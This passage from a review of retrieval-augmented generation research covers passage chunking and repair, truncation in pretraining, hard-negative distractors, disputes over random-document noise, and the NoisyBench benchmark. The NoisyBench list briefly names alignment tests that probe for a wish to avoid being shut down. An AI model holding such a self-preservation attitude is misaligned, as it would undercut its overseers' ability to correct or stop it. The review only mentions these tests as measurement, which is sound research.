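Restoring the second reason, the loss of the grain trade to the railway, would complete both passages in the bottom row. It would give someone who asks why the harbour closed a missing fact, but it would not help someone who wants the date.

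This complicates experiments on repairing passages, because a model that answers better after a repair may simply have received the missing fact. Puspitasari and colleagues don't separate incompleteness from insufficiency. They call a passage fragmented when it lacks information that the user's question requires, which is closer to insufficiency.

### Better cuts and repaired passages

In *Meta-Chunking*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid bad cuts by using a language model to choose where to divide a document. One version has the model judge whether neighbouring pieces of text belong together, and cuts between them depending on how strongly the model favours one answer. Another uses the model to measure how predictable each sentence is from the text before it, and looks for places to cut where a sentence is more predictable than its neighbours.

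They tested these methods on four sets of questions about long documents, with Qwen2-7B answering from the five best passages. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Where the cuts fall | 2WikiMultihopQA | Qasper | MultiFieldQA (English) | MultiFieldQA (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed length | 11.89 | 9.45 | 29.89 | 22.45 |
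| At sentence boundaries | 11.74 | 10.15 | 28.30 | 21.85 |
| Where Qwen2-7B judges best | 13.20 | 11.37 | 33.56 | 24.45 |

The model's cuts scored 1.3 to 3.7 points higher than fixed-length cuts. Keeping sentences whole lowered the score in three of the four columns, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a broken last sentence hardly matters. But the model took almost two and a half hours to divide the 2WikiMultihopQA documents, compared with a fifth of a second for fixed-length cuts.

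Zhao and colleagues also tried repair on CRUD, a Chinese benchmark for RAG. A model listed what each passage lacked, discarded doubtful items and wrote the rest into the passage. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares both the words and their order. Fixed-length passages scored 42.1, cutting the text in better places raised this to as much as 45.2, and the full system reached 46.1. Without the rewriting step, the system scored 45.9, so repair added little.

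Puspitasari and colleagues instead repair passages after retrieving them. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, scores each passage for completeness. If the score is too low, the system fetches the neighbouring text from the source document, and the small model uses the question to guide how it condenses the passage and the added text into one passage. The system then checks whether the passages cover everything the question requires and, if they don't, searches again, for up to three rounds in total.

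They tested the system on seven datasets covering short answers, long answers and fact-checking. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, it scored 66.85 F1 on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from more than one article. ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, scored 64.20, the highest of the nine baselines. Ordinary RAG scored 44.85. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the system's accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 83.6% for the best baseline.

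Without the repair stage, the HotpotQA score fell 7.4 points to 59.45. But that stage also re-ranks the passages and decides when to search again, so we can't attribute the whole drop to repair. A more informative test kept the stage but replaced the small model's judgment of completeness with simple rules, such as whether the passage ended with a full stop and had matching brackets. This version scored 61.25, 5.6 points below the full system, which suggests that many passages that look finished still lack something important.

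The repaired version of the sentence about the resignation names the prime minister, John Smith, and adds details about weeks of public pressure and an investigation into financial misconduct. A model could answer several new questions from it, so the result does not show that completeness itself helped.

Some of the reported figures are also doubtful. On HotpotQA, apart from rounding, every baseline's scores with Qwen-turbo are 0.90 times its scores with GPT-4o-mini, and its scores with DeepSeek-V3 are 1.05 times its scores with GPT-4o-mini. Separate measurements would almost never give the same ratios for every baseline, so the baseline results for Qwen-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 are probably not real measurements.

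A further test reduced passage length from 512 to 64 tokens. Ordinary RAG's score fell from 57.71 to 31.80, and the repair system's fell from 66.85 to 54.95. But 57.71 is almost 13 points above the main result for ordinary RAG on HotpotQA and identical to the main result on a different dataset. The number of passages also stayed the same, so shorter passages gave the model less text overall.

### Finding a passage and using it

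Better ways of cutting or repairing passages can help the retriever find the right passage or help the model use it. Most studies don't separate these two effects. For example, Zhao and colleagues' rewritten passages had an average similarity to the queries of 0.841, compared with 0.805 for fixed-length passages, so some of their small gain may have come from better retrieval.

Cutting documents into passages more carefully does little by itself to improve retrieval. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared eight chunking methods using three embedding models. In two collections of a million documents each, ending passages at sentence boundaries raised or lowered the share of relevant documents found in the top 100 results by at most about one percentage point. Having a model add a note on how each passage fits into its document rarely improved retrieval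 significantly.

*Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) reports a similar result for finding the evidence. In English articles, fixed-length cuts recovered 96.7% of the evidence, and a method that cuts at natural breaks where possible recovered 96.8%. A common precaution is to overlap neighbouring passages, so that a sentence cut off in one appears whole in the next. In English, this lowered the share of evidence recovered by 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the repeated text took up space, though the smaller of these drops could be due to chance.

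*Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?* (Qu, Bao and Tu, 2024) compared passages with a fixed number of sentences to passages grouped by meaning, testing retrieval and answers separately. Cutting where the meaning changed helped most when the researchers had joined short, unrelated documents, raising one retrieval score from 44 to 64. On the long documents in the evidence test, the scores for finding evidence differed by no more than 1.6 points. GPT-4o-mini's answers were also almost equally close to the reference answers whichever method was used. But the methods often retrieved the same evidence sentences, so this was a weak test of whether a model makes better use of complete passages.

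Brådland and colleagues measured how far passages depend on one another. They had a model answer questions about a passage, first with that passage alone and then with related passages added, and counted the passage as independent if the answers stayed the same. Independence correlated only weakly (0.14) with the factual correctness of the final answers, accounting for less than 2% of the variation. The paper reports a much larger figure, a 56.2% improvement, by comparing the most independent passages with the least independent ones. Independence also correlated with retrieval quality (0.12), so even this small effect may not come entirely from better use of the passages. Limiting each passage to a single concept did not help.

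*From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects better. In the study, GPT-4o-mini replaced pronouns and abbreviations with the names they stood for, which barely improved retrieval. The largest average gain among eight embedding models was from 0.814 to 0.826 on a ranking score with a maximum of 1.

They then tested seven language models on question-answering datasets with the original and rewritten passages. Accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, rose by 0.1 to 7.8 points, and the smaller model gained more in two of the three model families. Accuracy on the yes/no questions of BoolQ never rose by more than 0.3 points. On SQuAD, one model's F1 score rose from 40 to 80, which is hard to attribute to pronouns alone. F1 penalizes extra words, so some of the gain may have come from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

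In one example, a passage explains that a straight path in space-time, seen as a curved line in space, is called a ballistic trajectory, and then describes the motion of a basketball. When asked for the name of the path, a small Llama model answered "a basketball thrown from the ground" after reading the original and "ballistic trajectory" after reading a version without pronouns. The original passage already contained the names, so the rewriting made the text clearer but didn't restore anything that had been cut.

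There is therefore little direct evidence that completeness helps a model use a passage when the shortened passage still contains the answer and no rival passage is present. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, models lost only a few points after a program deleted half the words, which suggests that any benefit is small.

### Truncated documents in training

Models also encounter cut documents during training. Developers usually join documents into one long stream and divide it into sequences of equal length, which cuts many documents in two. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, argue that this teaches models to ignore context. Suppose an article reports an earthquake on Monday morning and repeats the time in a closing summary, but the cut separates the summary from the rest. The model is then trained to predict "Monday morning" from text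 that gives no clue to the day. It may learn to produce such details without basing them on the context.

They illustrate the argument with a sequence of zeros and ones. The first digit is random, and each later digit matches it with a fixed probability, say 90%. A learner trained on whole sequences gives the second digit a 90% chance of matching the first. Another learner trains only on sequences that lack the first digit. Any two later digits match each other with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so when this learner sees a whole sequence, it gives the second digit only an 82% chance of matching the first. It relies too little on the most informative digit, however much training data it has. The error shrinks as the learner sees more of the sequence.

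Best-fit Packing avoids unnecessary cuts by dividing only the documents that are too long for one sequence. It then takes the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the sequence where it leaves the least empty space. In the paper's example, five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens go into sequences of 8. Joining the documents end to end and dividing the result every 8 tokens cuts three of them, while packing cuts only the longest and uses the same number of sequences.

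Ding and colleagues trained language models with 13 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of either joined or packed documents. The table shows the models' scores in percent for two sequence lengths.

| Test | Joined, 2,048 tokens | Packed, 2,048 tokens | Joined, 8,192 tokens | Packed, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 45.6 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| MemoTrap | 35.6 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 40.3 |
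| Reading comprehension (average) | 46.7 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 49.0 |
| Common sense and world knowledge (average) | 64.4 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 64.1 |

NQ-Swap replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name and counts a response as right if it follows the passage. MemoTrap gives an instruction that conflicts with a phrase the model has memorized. Packing helped most on these two tests, which require the model to follow the prompt over its parametric knowledge, and much less on questions it has to answer from that knowledge. This is good evidence that training on cut-off documents weakens a model's use of context.

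It is much weaker evidence about why models favour complete passages, because Ding and colleagues never gave their models a choice between a complete passage and a cut one. A model trained on many fragments might learn to rely on them less, but it might also learn to handle them better than a model that has rarely seen any. Packing also helped only about half as much on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap with the longer sequences, which cut the stream a quarter as often. Cut documents may therefore matter less in models trained on much longer sequences.

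## Retrieved passages that resemble the question but do not answer it

A search system ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so the ones it returns by mistake tend to be on the right subject. For example, the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network in April 2005, but a search for that date also finds a passage about a later dubbed version, which reached the channel on September 29, 2007. When Llama 3.2 3B was asked when the cartoon first aired there and read the correct passage followed by this one, it gave the 2007 date.

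The example comes from *The Distracting Effect* by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), which introduces a way to measure how strongly a passage misleads a model. Other researchers have compared hard negatives with random distractors but disagree about whether the random ones do harm, make no difference or help.

### The distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues give a model a question and one irrelevant passage. They tell it to answer from the passage alone and to write NO-RESPONSE if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is one minus the probability of abstaining:

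DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question and p is the passage. If the model abstains with a probability of 30%, the passage scores 0.7. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer. The researchers put NO-RESPONSE in the answer slot, run the model once and look up the probability of the phrase's first token.

The score is meaningful only for passages that lack the answer, so Amiraz and colleagues dropped any passage that contained the text of the correct answer. They also used another model to find and drop passages that implied it.

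A model might also fail to abstain because it ignores the passage and answers from parametric knowledge, so even a harmless passage would get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they only compare scores between passages for the same question. If the model tends to answer that question from memory, the scores of all the passages for it should rise by a similar amount.

This reply works if the passage has no effect on the model's output. But a passage may also help the model recall information from its training, which would raise the score of that passage alone. The reply also doesn't address the fixed cut-offs that Amiraz and colleagues use for all questions, where a passage is a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2.

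Results from a later study suggest that memory is not the main cause of high scores. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of questions. Without any passages, it correctly answered 69% of TriviaQA questions, 44% of Natural Questions and 20% of PopQA. Hard distractors were least common in TriviaQA, where they should have been most common if memory were the main cause. With the best search method, 45% of TriviaQA questions had a hard distractor among the top ten passages, compared with 76% for each of the other two sets. The searches for TriviaQA may also have found more relevant passages, leaving less room for distractors.

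### Four types of written distractor

Some questions have no good distractors in the collection, so Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four passages for every question, each of a different type.

| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses the subject without giving the answer | When was Abraham Lincoln born? His eldest son, Robert, was born on August 1, 1843. |
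| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would be different | What is a traditional fifth-anniversary gift? In ancient Rome, couples went on a week-long hunting trip. |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer but denies it | It is a common misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings. |
| Modal | Presents a wrong answer as a possibility | The pyramids may have been built using a sloping embankment that wound around them. |

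Modal passages were the most distracting of the four types on average, and related-topic passages were the least. The passage about Lincoln's son contains a date of birth, but the date is clearly someone else's. The passage about the pyramids tentatively answers the question itself, so a model that repeats the answer may be following its instructions. Because modal passages give weak evidence for a false claim, they are not strictly irrelevant context.

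Ordinary search results were also highly distracting. The top irrelevant passage from the best search method was the most distracting more often than one from any other source, although for about 48% of questions another source produced a more distracting passage. The researchers also searched for passages close to the question but far from its answer, by subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's. These passages were among the least distracting, so closeness to the correct answer may be part of what makes a wrong passage distracting.

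### Better search brings stronger distractors

Among irrelevant search results, the higher-ranked ones were more distracting on average. With a reranker, a model that compares each of the top results with the question and reorders them, the irrelevant passages in the first few positions were even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage that misleads the search system is also likely to mislead the model that reads it.

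An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues chose distractors with ADORE, a retriever trained to tell hard negatives from relevant passages. With one distractor beside the gold passage, Llama 2 7B answered 40.7% of questions correctly when ADORE chose the distractor and 42.8% when their usual retriever did.

Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) counted hard distractors for four search methods. BM25 matches words, while BGE compares embeddings. The table shows averages over the three question sets, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the reader.

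| Search method | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 5 | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 10 | Accuracy with the top 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| BM25 with reranker | 49.3% | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 62.8% | 68.0% |
| BGE with reranker | 52.7% | 65.5% | 68.5% |

The better retrieval methods returned hard distractors for more questions but still led to more correct answers, because they also found the right passage more often. These results therefore don't support using a worse retriever. For more than 60% of questions, at least one retrieved passage scored above 0.8. The study concludes that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy for all of these questions, which overstates the result, because many of them may still have been answered correctly.

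Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. If a passage answers the question in unexpected words and the check misses the answer, a good model will answer from the passage, which will then look like a hard distractor. Better search methods probably find more of these passages. But these errors can't explain the whole pattern, because a passage that contained the answer should not make the model do worse when it also has the gold passage.

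### How far models agree

Amiraz and colleagues scored the same passages with seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models ranked the passages in much the same order, so the researchers conclude that how distracting a passage is depends little on the model.

That conclusion holds for the order of the passages but not for their scores. One passage explains that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.44 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon 3 3B named that film even when it also had a passage with the correct one, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The passage about the later *One Piece* broadcast scored 1.00 for all seven models. Larger models may be better at detecting that a passage denies a claim than that a true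 statement answers a slightly different question, but two examples are far too few to establish this.

The score also depends on how well a model follows instructions. Falcon 3 3B often answered when it should have abstained, whatever the passage contained, so almost every passage appeared to distract it.

### Harm beside a gold passage

In the scoring test, the model reads only the distractor. To see whether the score predicts harm when the correct answer is also available, Amiraz and colleagues paired gold passages from Natural Questions with weak or hard distractors. They tried both orders and averaged the results. The table shows each model's accuracy with the gold passage alone and how many percentage points it lost with each kind of distractor.

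| Model | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors hurt performance far more than weak ones in every model. The largest model lost the least, but it still lost about 6 points from a single hard distractor. The score predicts errors even under a different prompt that doesn't mention abstaining, which is good evidence that it measures something useful. Amiraz and colleagues also used hard distractors to train more robust models.

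A distractor's effect also depends on its position. In the 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B was given five passages, one of them relevant. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the hard one was in the middle and about 7 when it came last, closest to the question. Relevant passages were also most useful near the beginning or end. This may explain why reordering real search results hardly ever helped, since both relevant passages and distractors have more influence in those positions.

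Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, put one relevant passage among four weak distractors or four hard ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard ones, depending on the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 90.3% with weak distractors and 83.5% with hard ones. In the previous table, accuracy was about 5 to 8 points lower with a single hard distractor than with a single weak one. The studies marked answers differently, but the comparison suggests that the first hard distractor causes much of the drop in accuracy.

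Standard measures of search quality can't distinguish these two sets of results, because each contains one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Trappolini and colleagues propose a measure that can:

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ )

Here k is the number of passages, and u⁺ is the probability that the model answers when given a relevant passage alone. For an irrelevant passage, u⁻ is the negative of its distracting effect. The researchers set γ to 1/3, so distraction counts a third as much as usefulness, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

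Suppose the relevant passage has a u⁺ of 1. If each of the other four passages has a distracting effect of 0.1, the sum inside the brackets is 1/5 − 0.4/15, or about 0.17, and the final score is 0.54. If each has a distracting effect of 0.9, the sum is 1/5 − 3.6/15, or −0.04, and the score is 0.49. Across five datasets and six models, this measure correlated with the accuracy of the final answers up to 36% more strongly than traditional measures.

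### The claim that random documents help

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that random documents could improve accuracy. This is surprising because, if hard negatives do harm by resembling the question, random documents should be almost harmless rather than helpful.

The experiments used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write NO-RES if no document contained one. The program stopped every response after 15 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the extra documents came first, followed by the gold document and then the question.

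| Extra documents | Llama 2, hard negatives | Llama 2, random | MPT, random | Phi-2, random | Falcon, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 43.1 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 29.1 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 | – | – | – |

Hard negatives lowered Llama 2's accuracy far more than random documents did, and most of the drop came from the first one. The evidence that random documents help is much less consistent. Llama 2 lost almost 8 points with one random document, recovered as more were added, and ended up 2 points ahead with fourteen. MPT gained 8 points, Phi-2 gained slightly with one or two documents, and Falcon's accuracy only fell. The gold document's position also mattered. When it came first, far from the question, 18 random documents lowered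 Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%.

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test in which the model read search results that did not always include the gold document. With four retrieved documents, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding 15 random documents raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the starting figure.

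Random Wikipedia passages might have helped by giving the model examples of the kind of text it would have to process, so the researchers also tried Reddit posts and strings of random words. With four retrieved documents, accuracy was 27.9% when they added 15 Reddit posts and 26.3% when they added 15 strings of random words. The researchers suggest that extra text may prevent a model's attention from becoming too concentrated. The entropy of the attention scores, which measures how evenly the model spreads its attention, roughly tripled when they added random documents to the gold document. But they did not show that this change caused the gains, and they leave the explanation open.

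Two other papers disagree on whether adding noise can help. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) compares several kinds of noise and classes some as harmful, such as false statements and spelling errors, and others as beneficial, with ungrammatical strings of words helping most. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) added documents at ten levels of similarity to the question, including some of the least similar in the collection. They found no setting that beat the gold documents alone.

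### The 15-token limit and the reproduction

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues repeated the original experiments in *The Powerless Noise* (July 2026) and obtained similar results. With the gold document and 14 random ones, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.7%. With four retrieved documents and 15 random ones, it rose from 18.7% to 26.1%.

They then changed parts of the setup that might have disadvantaged the models. Chat models are trained on input in a chat template, a fixed format that separates the user's message from the reply, but the original experiments supplied plain text. The 15-token limit could also cut off a response before it reached the answer. When asked who was running for lieutenant governor of Georgia, one model began by stating which document contained the answer and reached the limit before naming anyone.

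The table shows accuracy for two models with the gold document alone and with fourteen random documents added. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The final change removed both the five-token request and the option to write NO-RES.

| Setup | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15 tokens | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
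| Chat template added | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| New instruction | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

In the first row, Llama 3's accuracy is 53 points higher with random documents added, apparently because they stopped the model from treating the prompt as a form to fill in. With only the gold document, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line followed by part of the instruction, and almost all of these were wrong. Once it had a suitable prompt, the model did better with the gold document alone, so the random documents did not help it find the answer.

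The token limit could also create a false drop in accuracy by cutting off answers. With the chat template, random documents lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 32 points, while wrong answers that had been cut off rose by 33 points, from about 15% of all its responses to about 48%. Truncation can therefore account for the whole drop. With a 100-token limit, accuracy no longer fell.

Truncation doesn't explain every result. With the chat template and the 15-token limit, Llama 2 improved from 9.1% to 22.9% as random documents were added, although the share of its responses that were both wrong and cut off rose slightly, from about 49% to 53%. It also gained 14 points from random documents after the limit was raised to 100 tokens. With that higher limit and only the gold document, about half of its wrong answers contained NO-RES, even though the document contained the answer. The gain disappeared once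 the instruction no longer offered NO-RES as an option.

Three newer models did not benefit from random documents even in the original setup. Adding fourteen random documents lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.4% for Mistral, from 71.3% to 68.6% for Falcon 3 and from 59.6% to 52.3% for Qwen 2.5. With all the changes in place, every model tested lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The one exception was Qwen 2.5, which rose from 76.1% to 78.4% under a second version of the new instruction that allowed the model to say it was unsure.

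Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the experimental setup and is not a general benefit of noise. Their evidence is strong when the prompt contains the gold document, but some details are less certain. They rule out the 4-bit compression of the original models as a cause, yet their full-precision Llama 2 fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with fourteen random documents, while the compressed version gained slightly. Another full-precision run with the same prompt scored 61.0%. The difference between the two full-precision runs is much larger than the original 2-point gain for Llama 2.

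The longer limit may also have inflated the scores, because a response counts as correct if it contains the answer anywhere. A model that copies most of a 100-word document could pass without identifying the answer. This would raise accuracy in every condition, so it probably did not hide a large benefit from noise.

The reproduction also leaves the 35% figure partly unexplained. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated that test only with the original prompt and limit, and made their improvements only in tests with the gold document. The same problems probably affected both kinds of test. In the original study, the four retrieved documents contained the text of a correct answer for 48% of questions, but Llama 2 answered only 18.7% correctly. Some of those matches were surely coincidental, but cut-off answers and unnecessary use of NO-RES could explain much of the gap. Running the test again with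 the improved setup would show how much they contributed.

### Similarity rank and harm

The reproduction confirmed, in the original setup, that hard negatives do more harm than random documents. This finding is separate from the dispute over random documents. But Leto and colleagues found no clear link between a document's similarity to the question and the harm it did.

Researchers gave Mistral 7B five gold documents for each question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that require long answers. The score is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. With the gold documents alone, the score was 50.7. It was 49.9 when they added documents ranked about 5th to 10th in similarity to the question, and 49.2 when they added documents ranked about 95th to 100th. The more similar documents lowered the score slightly less, though all three differences are within the margin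 of error. Scores also showed no consistent trend when the added documents were drawn from across the whole collection.

Several features of this test could have hidden a link between similarity and harm. Five gold documents support the answer much more strongly than one. Long answers can include a wrong detail without leaving out the right ones, and this score doesn't penalize extra claims. The added documents were simply ones outside the gold set, so some of the most similar may have contained correct answers and offset the harm done by others.

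The most important difference between the studies by Leto and colleagues and Amiraz and colleagues is probably how they chose distractors. Amiraz and colleagues selected hard distractors that had already led a model to answer when it should have abstained, while Leto and colleagues selected documents by similarity alone. Similar passages are more likely to mislead, but similarity is a weak predictor because a passage can closely resemble a question without suggesting any answer to it. For example, a search for when *One Piece* reached Cartoon Network might return a passage about its characters, which contains no date to confuse with the right one.

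### Topic or length

Adding hard negatives also makes the prompt longer, so a fall in accuracy could be due to the length. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the distractors' content, researchers need to change the topic of the distractors while keeping the amount of text the same.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, did this with two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each prompt had 20 extracts of 50 words each, only one of which contained the answer. In one condition, the other 19 were the highest-ranked wrong results from a word-matching search. In the second, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with low-ranked passages from the same collection.

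Phi-2 gave the exact answer to 52.5% of questions with the gold extract alone, 24.5% with 19 hard negatives and 30.5% after the replacement. Qwen's figures were 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5%, though its 4.5-point gain after the replacement could be due to chance. Both models improved more clearly on measures that give credit for longer or partly correct answers.

The replacement recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss. The rest may not be due to length, because four hard negatives remained in the prompt, and a few can cause most of the loss. The result also depended on the length of the extracts. When Repantis and colleagues used 80-word extracts instead of 50-word ones, replacing the hard negatives made no difference to Qwen's exact answers. They suggest that longer extracts make it clearer which one contains the answer.

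In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 270 questions about 85 whole reports, papers, manuals and other long documents. Each prompt contained the source document, either alone or with two or four distractors of 10 to 40 pages. Hard-negative distractors came from searches for documents on the same topic, and both a model and human reviewers checked that they did not contain the answer. Random distractors were hard negatives from other questions, so the two kinds were similar in type and length. A separate model judged whether each answer was correct.

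| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Two hard negatives | 0.737 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
| Two random | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.726 |
| Four hard negatives | 0.707 | 0.726 | 0.682 |
| Four random | 0.748 | 0.711 | 0.707 |

For gpt-5-mini, topic mattered more than length. It lost only 4 correct answers out of 206 when four random documents roughly tripled the amount of text, but it lost 15 with four hard negatives. Across the tests with two and four documents combined, the gap between hard negatives and random documents has a p-value of 0.016, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time if topic made no difference.

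The results for the other two models give less support. With four documents, gemini-3.5-flash answered only four more questions correctly with hard negatives than with random ones. Grok-4.3 did slightly better with hard negatives when there were two documents and worse when there were four. Averaged over the three models, hard negatives lowered accuracy more than random documents did, by about 1 point with two documents added and by less than 2 points with four.

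Luo and colleagues based their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions. Choosing one of three models for this reason makes a chance result more likely. Their p-value of 0.016 is just below the 0.017 threshold that a standard correction for three comparisons would require. They ran each test only once and describe the effect as small and directional.

The hard negatives were also longer than the random documents, by about 11% of the total text with two documents and 6% with four. This probably explains little of the gap for gpt-5-mini, since adding far more random text hardly affected it. Some random documents may have been on the right topic by chance, which would make the measured gap too small.

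## Tests with realistic documents, conversations and tools

Most of the experiments so far add a few passages to a question. Prompts in deployed systems also contain old conversations and tool outputs, and users want more than answers to factual questions. Lee and colleagues released NoisyBench in January 2026 to imitate these conditions.

### NoisyBench

NoisyBench combines eleven existing tests in four areas:

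- Finding answers in documents: MultihopRAG, MuSiQue and the search questions that Pham, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *SealQA* (2025).
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic puzzles), AIME25 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).
- Alignment: Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct, which look for potentially harmful attitudes such as a wish to avoid being shut down, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.
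- Tool use: the retail and airline parts of TauBench, in which the model uses tools to handle customers' requests.

Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions. One has no distractor, and the other three put random documents, random chat history or a hard negative before the question. The chat history comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The document tests already had hard negatives. For the other tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them as long texts that echo the problem's details and typical mistakes without giving or changing the answer. Most distractors are over 12,000 tokens long, except those for AIME25.

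The table shows each model's average over the eleven tests, as the paper reports it.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
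| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every kind of distractor lowered the average score of all seven models, and hard negatives lowered each one the most. The size of the drop varied widely between tests. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25. In contrast, DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost under 7 points on MultihopRAG and almost 35 on AIME25.

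When Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractor but kept the total length the same, accuracy fell further than with any single kind, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Among the six sizes of Qwen3 model they tested, larger models generally lost less accuracy, but the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models performed almost identically.

### The drop of "up to 80%"

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, and they kept that figure in the version listed by the ICLR conference. The 80% drop was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored far below the other models even on clean questions. The largest drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 38%.

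As noted earlier, the harmonic mean exaggerates this model's loss because of its score of 0.8 on one tool-use test, the retail part of TauBench. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of all eleven scores add up to 1.74, so one test accounts for 72% of the sum:

11 / 1.74 ≈ 6.3

Leaving that test out of both averages reduces the drop in the harmonic mean from 81% to 51%. The next table compares the reported losses from hard negatives with losses calculated from the ordinary average of the same eleven scores.

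| Model | Reported loss | Ordinary average, clean | Ordinary average, hard negative | Loss by ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 80.2 | 57.0 | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4% | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34.2% | 75.8 | 57.1 | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.3% | 75.4 | 59.8 | 20.6% |
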